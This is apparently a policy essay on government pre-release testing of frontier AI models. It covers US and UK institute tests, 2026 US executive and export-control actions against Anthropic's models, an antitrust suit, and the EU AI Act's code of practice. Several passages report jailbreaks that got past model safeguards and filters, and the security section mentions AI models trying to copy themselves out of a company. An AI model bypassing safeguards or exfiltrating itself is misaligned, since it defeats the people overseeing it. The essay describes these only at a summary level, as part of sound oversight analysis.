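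The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument is in some tension with its view that current evaluations cannot establish whether a model is safe. A regulator that blocked products based on such tests would make serious mistakes. The institute answers that regulators in other sectors got good evidence because companies could not sell anything without it, so the power to block sales has to come first. This seems right for the long run, but it offers little to an official who lacks statutory power and has a model arriving next month. That official can still ask the company to promise a written answer to every serious finding before release. The company keeps the final decision, but a senior person there has to make it knowing the test results, and there is a record if things go wrong.

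### The joint tests of late 2024

The American and British institutes first tested models together in the autumn of 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 before its release in December. They published a report on each model in the weeks after its release.

Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with earlier ones. The comparison matters because a new model adds little to what an attacker can do if a model already on the market does equally well on the tests. The tests of both Sonnet and o1 covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The Sonnet tests also covered the strength of its safeguards.

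In the American cybersecurity test, models attempted 40 publicly available challenges that required finding and exploiting flaws in practice systems. Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%), and the best earlier model solved 14 (35%). OpenAI's o1 solved 18 (45%), four more than the best earlier model. With only 40 tasks, four extra successes are weak evidence of a real lead, and the British institute's separate set of challenges did not show o1 ahead. Two competent testers could therefore have ranked the same model differently, which is a good reason to use more than one tester.

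The clearest finding, from both institutes, was that jailbreaks routinely got past the built-in Sonnet safeguards they tested. Researchers had already found the same with other companies' models. The American institute used only publicly known methods, so an attacker could have repeated the result without special skill.

Both reports warned that the testers had limited time and resources, and that more of either might have changed the findings. The testers could have missed a dangerous ability. Neither report recommended for or against releasing the model. Models have since become far more capable, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the exercise showed that two governments could test a commercial model before release without a leak or a public quarrel.

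In 2025 the work shifted towards finding specific faults and getting companies to fix them. That September, OpenAI reported that the American institute had found security flaws in ChatGPT's agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. British testers had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic reported the same month that the two institutes had found ways around the filters that block dangerous requests, and that it had redesigned part of the system in response. Anthropic also found that testers were more effective when they had several versions of a system, internal documents and repeated access over time. This evidence is useful to anyone negotiating how much access testers should get.

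The companies chose which faults to describe, so readers cannot tell from these accounts how many remain. The accounts do show that testing has an advantage over a published promise, because a tester can find a flaw the company did not know about, and the company can fix it without first settling whether it has broken a commitment. However, Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic were building "cosier relationships" with the testing bodies as part of an attempt to avoid strict rules.

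### New names and new agreements

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented this as a move away from regulation, but kept the voluntary testing of models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. For companies with agreements, less changed in practice than one might expect from the new names, because national security testing had been central from the start. Bias and other societal harms lost the most attention. The Bletchley statement had included societal harms among the subjects for government testing, and Hogarth had made them one of his institute's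 four areas of work.

On the day it renamed its institute, the UK government also announced a memorandum with Anthropic. It signed others with OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These memoranda are public, unlike the American testing agreements of 2024, but they deal largely with using AI in public services, investing in Britain and supporting science. They mention the institute mainly in promises of joint research and information sharing, and they do not specify how many days of testing it gets.

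On its website, the AI Security Institute refers to pre-deployment access to leading models and "privileged access" to companies' development methods, and it reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. But companies still decided whether to provide access to each model. Google DeepMind, the only company that had provided a model by April 2024, gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after releasing it.

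The arrangement worked well in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. However, Anthropic had its own reasons to want an independent assessment of its alarming claim, and it was not rushing to sell the model. A company trying to launch before a close rival might have been less willing to share its model.

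The American institute widened its arrangements on 5 May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release and for joint research. Developers may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards for national security tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This publicly answers a question about depth of access that the 2024 announcement left open, although "may" leaves the choice to the developer.

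CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to its announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new terms reflect the commerce secretary's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan. Testing therefore continued under Trump, who revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, but the new administration could change the arrangements without a vote in Congress. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* quotes the institute's new director, Chris Fall, who said that the wider collaboration would help it expand its work "at a critical moment". The institute had now announced agreements with five developers, but not with Meta, which had told Politico in 2024 that it should answer only to American rules.

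## Giving companies a reason to sign and comply

No law required developers to sign testing agreements with the American institute, and the tests took staff time and could uncover faults shortly before a launch. Anyone drafting a similar agreement needs to know why companies signed anyway, because they are unlikely to keep a promise for long once their reason for making it is gone.

### Why companies sign

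Some companies sign because they expect a harsher law if they refuse. Harris's public warning about new legislation in May 2023 probably helped produce the White House commitments, though several of the companies were also asking for regulation. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, adds that joining a voluntary scheme gives a company its best argument against a compulsory one. This incentive weakens when legislation becomes less likely. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and one of its reasons was that the political climate had turned against regulation.

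Summits give companies publicity. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reprints an Associated Press photograph from Bletchley of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis posing with Harris, Sunak and the UN secretary-general. A young company gains standing from such a picture, but it benefits immediately, whether or not it later lets officials test its models, as Britain found after Bletchley. At Seoul, governments partly corrected for this by making the next summit the deadline for meeting commitments. They could go further and invite only companies that met the previous deadline.

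Companies also sign to influence later rules. The Seoul text largely described what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. California then required large developers to publish safety frameworks, a type of document these three companies had helped to invent.

Government contracts give officials more lasting leverage over companies. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. The White House budget office turned it into purchasing principles, and the Department of Energy made compliance with them material to winning a contract and receiving payment. A clause the department introduced in 2026 also covers subcontractors at every level, so it can apply to a developer that doesn't sell directly to the department. The order concerns political neutrality, but an agency could set similar contract terms for safety testing.

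An agency could reward testing without making it compulsory. For example, it could mark bids out of 100 and give five marks for taking part in government tests. A developer that refused could still bid, but to win it would have to outscore a participating rival by more than five marks on everything else. Tillipman thinks such an advantage often becomes a minimum requirement later.

Access to government expertise is harder to value. Officials know things about attackers that companies do not. OpenAI clearly gained when the American institute found security flaws in ChatGPT's agent in 2025, although OpenAI's account does not show whether the testers used classified information. Companies cannot count on receiving such information, because under Trump's June 2026 order officials share classified assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos.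 Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about what companies get in return for their models.

Finally, a president can pressure companies with powers that Congress granted for other purposes. Biden did this in 2024 with a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act. A company gains little by refusing to share information that officials can compel. In June 2026 the Trump administration used a different power, export controls, to much greater effect.

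### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Critics suspect that large AI firms use voluntary schemes to delay binding law and to write terms that favor them over smaller rivals.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* applies this argument to the June 2026 order. Trump told agencies to design a testing framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. Developers and officials would together choose "trusted partners" to receive new models early, but the order has no criteria for choosing them. Firms with good access to officials can tolerate this vagueness, and the law firm A&O Shearman soon urged companies to approach agencies and position themselves for selection. The essay shows how capture could happen but doesn't identify a smaller company that lost business because of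 it.

There is better evidence that industry shapes the terms. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials pushed for 14, and Trump signed a version with 30. Defence contractors had earlier narrowed a Pentagon cybersecurity standard and slowed its introduction for years. AI companies also lobbied over the EU code and state bills. But firms lobby against compulsory rules whether or not a voluntary scheme exists, so this doesn't prove that the voluntary schemes caused the delay.

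Some companies have meanwhile asked for binding rules. An OpenAI executive told Politico in June 2026 that the company would press for mandatory evaluations. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Amodei calling that month for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". Critics can reply that large firms can afford compulsory tests more easily than small ones, so a mandate would entrench them too. Their charge is then very hard to disprove, because they can treat a company's opposition to a law as delay and its support as entrenchment. It would be more informative to see whether a company backs a particular bill whose duties would cost it money.

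Defenders of voluntary schemes reply that early adopters raise the standard for everyone else. Tillipman describes two similar cases outside AI. American law required federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people could use. Suppliers documented that their products complied, other customers began asking for the same document, and many suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions. FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services, began as government guidance, became in practice a condition of selling to agencies, and was later written into law. In both cases, though, the federal government insisted on the standard and was a very large customer.

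Safety frameworks spread from Anthropic to a dozen companies without such a customer. The strictest promises spread less widely, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of theirs depend on what rivals do. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped* (2026) gives the underlying reason, which is that a voluntary scheme cannot bind an unwilling developer. Early adopters show that the commitments can be met, which makes it easier for legislators and customers to demand the same of everyone, but they have much less effect on a rival that nobody is pressing.

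### The antitrust limit

Developers that are afraid to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but a deal between rivals to withhold models carries legal risk in the United States, even when the motive is safety. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, for example by limiting what they produce. A company can still decide on its own to withhold a model.

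On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Huamani adds that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

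The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Showing that four leaders approved of the same essay would not be enough. The reported evidence of an agreement looks thin, since it includes no agreed pace, date or model. A private arrangement made afterwards would be much riskier for the companies. Amodei had seen the problem and asked the government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

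The legally safest structure is for each company to make its promise separately to a government and keep control of its own release dates. The Seoul commitments come close to this, because each company sets its own thresholds and halts independently. A clause requiring all signatories to delay their models until the slowest was ready would be riskier, and would not automatically be lawful because a government hosted the agreement. Conditional promises, such as Anthropic's undertaking to match its competitors' precautions, fall between these two in risk. Anthropic wrote that policy alone, but if several rivals adopted matching clauses after discussing them, a court might infer an agreement among them.

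### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order was partly a response to the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos in April. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch him sign it on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China catch up. Twelve days later, Trump signed the version with the shorter period.

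Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask for that decision, give officials access to a covered model, and help choose the trusted partners that receive it before its general release. Officials' access can begin 30 days before those partners receive the model, but the order does not specify how long the developer should then wait before releasing it generally.

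Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or its publicly available version, Fable 5. The rule applied to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

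Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never written one this broad.

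The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted all foreigners. A person who sends Fable a prompt also receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has exported the model. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June.

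The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon, an Anthropic investor) had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

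According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

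An earlier dispute made the government's motives harder to judge. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms that barred using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

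MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. OpenAI had already limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It said the government had requested the limit. Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

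Officials finished the testing framework in early August and briefed companies on it. They planned to give the details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know in *The Many Open Questions*. Among other things, he asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to the British institute.

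### Licensing in all but name, or a proportionate response

Conner also makes the fullest case for the first reading, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry had begun to miss Biden's style of regulation.

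On the second reading, the administration responded reasonably to a new danger. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before the export controls, considered even the 90-day draft about as mild as a serious response could be. Models that find and exploit software flaws can do harm within hours of release, and officials had no tool designed to deal with them. The controls lasted only 18 days. Conner himself concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set by statute.

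Both readings could be true, since a licence can be justified. The first describes OpenAI's launch well, where officials asked for a delay, the company complied, and it launched broadly once they were satisfied. It is less accurate as a description of a settled system. The voluntary framework did not yet exist when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, so the letter was not a penalty for declining to join it. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, which weakens the second reading more than the first. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, controlling only Anthropic's models did little to protect anyone from them. The government could have answered this objection by publishing its evidence, perhaps with the dangerous details removed.

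### Telling consent from pressure

A company meaningfully consents to government testing if it knows what officials are asking for, can refuse without punishment, and can challenge a decision it thinks is wrong. The 2026 measures did poorly on all three conditions.

| | June order and framework | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | none; the threshold is classified | none; the letter gave no specific details | none |
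| Right to refuse | yes, on paper | no | yes in law, but two weeks after the letter to Anthropic |
| Route of appeal | none under the order | a licence application or a lawsuit | none announced |

A government can publish its criteria without publishing the test. Tillipman accepts that officials must keep prompts and attack methods secret, and proposes making the method public and putting the classified details in an annex. This approach suits cybersecurity better than most subjects because a model either exploits a flaw or fails to. For instance, a government could announce that it will review any model that breaks into a specified kind of defended network without human help, while keeping secret which networks it uses.

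Calling an agreement "voluntary" is not enough to protect a company's right to refuse. The agreement could state that agencies will not count a refusal against a company when they award contracts, grant export licences or open investigations. Officials could still penalise the company on another pretext, so a drafter should also check how companies that refused before were treated. The Brennan Center observes that developers can apparently override the government's concerns under the order, but know that they might face legal and financial retaliation.

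An appeal must be quick to help a company with a model ready for sale. The agreement could require written reasons within two days and a decision within two weeks by someone outside the agency that imposed the restriction. Only Congress can guarantee more than that, and Conner wants Congress to combine a temporary power to restrict models with mandatory disclosure and court review.

The drafter should also give officials milder options than a shutdown. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for a security flaw in a frontier model. An agreement could list such remedies in order: a deadline for a fix, then limits on the risky functions, then access for vetted customers only, and withdrawal if all of these fail. With this list, Commerce could have asked Anthropic to restrict Fable's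 cybersecurity functions while hundreds of millions of people kept using the rest.

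## Tying a code of practice to a law: the European Union

The European Union passed its AI Act first, then had independent experts write a voluntary code on how to comply with it. Under the Act, a company can read its duties and the maximum fine in advance, whereas American companies in 2026 had to guess what would happen if they refused to cooperate.

### Duties in the law, methods in the code

The Act places duties on providers, the companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and put it on the EU market. Article 53 applies to all providers and requires them to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

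Systemic risk means, roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. Article 55 gives providers of models that pose this risk four more duties: to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; to assess and reduce the systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attackers.

The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much security is enough. As CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, product-safety laws like the Act usually leave these details to harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice, drawn up with help from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

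According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory that relies on the code to show compliance has less paperwork and more legal certainty than a company that shows compliance in other ways. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. If the Commission fines a signatory, the AI Act requires it to consider the company's commitments under the code.

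The code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". EU legislators repeated the point in an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a law article, says that complying with the code creates a "presumption of conformity", which would oblige the Commission to treat a signatory as compliant until it had evidence to the contrary, but only harmonised standards have that effect. A signatory that followed the code but overlooked a danger would have a good argument in its defence, but the Commission could still find a breach.

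A company that doesn't sign the code must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Which models carry the heavier duties

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's executive order. A common estimate of training compute is

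training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The table compares this model with four others.

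| Example model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Presumed systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | no |
| Medium | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | no |
| Medium, trained for longer | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | yes |
| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | yes |
| Large but sparse (600 billion parameters in all) | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | no |

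The medium model would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens. Later training could also take it over the threshold, because the Act counts all the compute used to train a model. If its developer used another 1.5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^25. The sparse model stays well below the threshold because it uses only a fifteenth of its parameters for each token, although it could be more capable than the medium model.

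The Act allows such results to be corrected. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter thought the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon be too low. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about five to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise it, give providers a quick way to contest it, or consider thresholds based on capabilities. A requirement that is reasonable for Google could overwhelm a small firm whose model exceeds the threshold in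 2028. The 2026 amendment did not change the threshold.

### Drafting the code, September 2024 to July 2025

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, four working groups then worked on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. Model providers also had their own workshop on 23 October and more in later rounds.

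The first draft came out on 14 November, and the European Commission asked participants for written comments by 28 November. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third in March 2025. Under *Article 56*, the code was due by 2 May, but it did not appear until 10 July. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to "substantive disagreements between stakeholders". If the experts had not finished by 2 August, the Commission could have written binding rules itself. That deadline gave companies a reason to keep negotiating, since they could expect less influence over rules that officials wrote alone.

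In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two civil society groups that monitor lobbying, argued that the separate workshops gave the big developers privileged access to the chairs, while most other participants had to make their case in very large meetings and written comments. The Commission had reason to meet providers separately, because they would have to carry out the measures and knew what was technically feasible. But it could have published detailed minutes, or given critics a similar workshop.

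Companies complained about the burden. Meta called the requirements in an early draft unworkable. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties by two years. The Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models.

The text changed considerably in response. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and the final version has ten. The substance also changed, as two provisions show.

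**External evaluation.** In the first draft, signatories promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, which quotes the measure, noted that the Act itself does not provide for external audits of this kind. The final text no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester, and it allows two exceptions:

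- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared.
- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

The final version is also much more precise. An evaluator must be independent of the company in its finances, operations and management. The company must give it adequate access, information, computing power and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The British and American testing agreements left several of these points vague or secret.

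The first exception is reasonable for a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, but it can also apply when the only model available for comparison was released before July 2025 and never went through the code's assessment. The second could tempt a company to offer such poor terms that no evaluator accepts. To discourage this, the code requires the company to justify the absence of evaluators to the AI Office and to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the model is safe enough.

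The first draft of the code named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final text requires every signatory to assess four. It includes automated AI research under loss of control and moves discrimination to a longer list of examples for companies to consider when they look for other risks. A company could therefore conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. The change suited companies that wanted a narrower code and disappointed groups that had joined the drafting to protect fundamental rights.

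### What signatories promise on safety

Georgetown University's CSET considered the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter uses the central idea of the Seoul commitments, that each company should write a safety framework, and adds a regulator who reads each one.

| Part of the chapter | In the Seoul commitments | Added by the EU code |
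|---|---|---|
| Framework | a published framework, with reasons for any changes | an unredacted copy for the AI Office and a review at least once a year |
| Risk tiers | thresholds of the company's choice | measurable tiers, based on capabilities, for four named risks |
| Model report | general reporting to the public | a detailed report to the AI Office for each model |
| External evaluation | "as appropriate" | required, with two exceptions |
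| Security | protection of unreleased weights | a minimum kind of attacker to defend against, and a list of measures |
| Incident reporting | none | fixed deadlines |

Suppose a company learns on 1 June that a model in training will cross the compute threshold, and plans to release it on 1 October. It must notify the Commission by 15 June. Its management must approve the framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the release, and the company must then give the AI Office a copy within five business days. If the company needs 20 business days to find outside evaluators and they need another 20 to test the model, it should start looking by early August.

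The framework must include a forecast of when the company will build a model that reaches its next risk tier. The annual review must cover whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The company must also record how and why it changes the framework. A company can still drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but the framework must remain at least "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could object to a weaker version.

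Risk tiers are the code's equivalent of thresholds. For each of the four named risks, a company defines at least one tier that its model has not yet reached and describes the safeguards it would need if the model reached that tier. The company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The company must include a safety margin in that judgement, to allow for tests that underestimate a model and safeguards that fail. It must also act if the risks are likely to become unacceptable soon. These requirements partly provide a rule for models that *might* have crossed a threshold, which OpenAI lacked for Astra. But each company chooses the size of its margin, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

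**Model report.** By the day it releases a model, the company must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. For each relevant evaluation, the company supplies at least five random samples of test inputs and the model's outputs, so that officials can check whether a reassuring score came from sensible tests. It also outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

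If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The model could then be in use for three weeks before officials saw the complete evidence. Officials cannot veto a release in advance, because the Act does not require a licence. Companies update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

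The public sees much less, because a company publishes summaries of its framework and its reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive information from them.

**Access after release.** Companies must also give some independent researchers free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after a researcher tells them of a finding.

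The code's security commitment requires companies to defend at least against a group comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. Companies must also guard against insiders, including any AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Each company decides whether to prepare for stronger attackers, such as foreign intelligence services. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

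The simplest way to meet the code's staffing rules is to put one senior executive in charge of monitoring risk and give that person no responsibility for research or product development. A company may organise itself differently if it can justify doing so. The rules are more specific than the Seoul text's "sufficient resources".

**Incident reporting.** The time limit starts when a company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly, in a serious incident:

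- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. A reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough to require a report, so a company cannot wait for its own investigation to finish.

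### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European firms that probably have no model above the threshold for systemic risk, so only the transparency and copyright chapters affect them now. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments is on the list.

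Meta also declined to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second objection has some merit when applied to external evaluation. A recital of the Act (an introductory passage that guides interpretation) mentions "internal or independent external testing", which suggests that a provider may choose, while the code normally requires outside evaluators. A company that has not signed could argue that good internal tests satisfy Article 55. This would be risky because the Commission decides whether the company's alternative is adequate, and nearly all its main competitors have accepted the stricter reading.

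Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. Because the experts had written the chapters separately, the Commission could still secure xAI's agreement on the most serious risks, but other companies may also sign only the parts they like.

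The safety chapter is far more demanding than the Seoul text, yet Meta was the only leading American developer to refuse it. Companies that had signed at Seoul already had much of the required paperwork, and refusing would not have exempted them from the law. Signing also earned them some goodwill from a regulator that would soon be able to fine them.

### The amendment of July 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, is the first major revision of the Act. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Despite a year of pressure for simplification, it leaves the rules for general-purpose models largely unchanged, including Articles 53 and 55 and the fines for breaching them, which it does not alter.

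Legislators have changed the code's legal standing. The original Article 56, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Legislators removed that power, reasoning that codes have too little legal effect to need it. The Commission now consults a board of national representatives, assesses whether a code is adequate, and publishes its assessment. Companies can rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate.

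The amendment also expands the AI Office's powers over AI *systems* that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company under investigation offers commitments to fix the problem, the Office can make them legally binding and punish a breach. The Act already allowed something similar for models with systemic risk.

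Using these powers requires staff. In July 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and pointed out that Britain's institute had recruited better even though it had no law to enforce. Legislators responded with a clause that promises the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but sets no staff number.

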